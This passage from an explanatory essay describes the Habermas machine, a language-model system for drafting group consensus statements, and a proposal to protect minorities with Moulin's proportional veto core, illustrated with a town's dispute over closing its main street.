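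The objection is weaker for residents who would otherwise have no say. A carer who cannot leave the house might prefer a twin to nothing, though a postal vote would let her speak for herself. Lazar and Manuali think language models are better suited to informal public life, where people look for information, organise, and hold their leaders to account. A model could, for example, help the pharmacist understand the traffic study before the council meets.

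### The Habermas machine and a veto for minorities

AI can also write new proposals that more people might accept. A system called the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts statements for a group that disagrees. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how it works:

1. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts 16 statements that try to express what the group has in common.
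2. Another model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The machine repeats this until it has four winning statements.
4. The members rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the final one.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups moved towards a common position after using the machine, and that minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements. But that influence was an average over many groups. In any one group, a narrow majority can override everyone else, because the Schulze method follows the majority.

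Chooi and colleagues would protect minorities with the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group that makes up a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than a share 1 − t of all the statements. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

A minority of 30 per cent can therefore block a statement only if it prefers more than 70 per cent of the statements to that one. If there are 100 statements and the whole minority ranks them in the same order, it can block the 29 it likes least, but it cannot secure its favourite. Likewise, the forty residents could block 39 statements about the main street and the sixty could block 59. Together they could block at most 98, so at least two statements remain.

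When a language model can generate endless statements, "70 per cent of the statements" means a set of statements that the model would produce 70 per cent of the time. Suppose it writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and an insult to a minority once. The insult can win under the Schulze method if a slight majority prefers it, but under the veto core any group larger than 1 per cent of the voters can block it.

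Chooi and colleagues developed a way to find a statement in or near the core by asking a sample of voters about a sample of statements. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, their method worked reliably, whereas the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly also worked well, but less well when the model did not know the population.

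With only two options, the protection disappears. If "closed" and "open" each count for half of the alternatives, a group that wants to block "closed" prefers only "open", which makes up 50 per cent of the alternatives. That is more than 1 − t only if the group contains more than half of the voters. The forty cannot block the closure, but the sixty can block the open street, so the result is the same as under majority rule.

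The weights given to the two options can change this. If "open" counted for 70 per cent of the alternatives, perhaps because the language model proposed it more often, any group larger than 30 per cent could block the closure. The forty who want the street open would win, and closing it would in effect require a 70 per cent majority. Whoever chose the language model would have set that threshold, possibly without knowing it.

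The machine is therefore most useful before the choice has narrowed to yes or no. It might draft a plan that closes the street except to deliveries and disabled drivers, and the forty could use their veto to block the harshest versions. If the council has already reduced the question to opening or closing the street, no wording can give the forty a share of the result.
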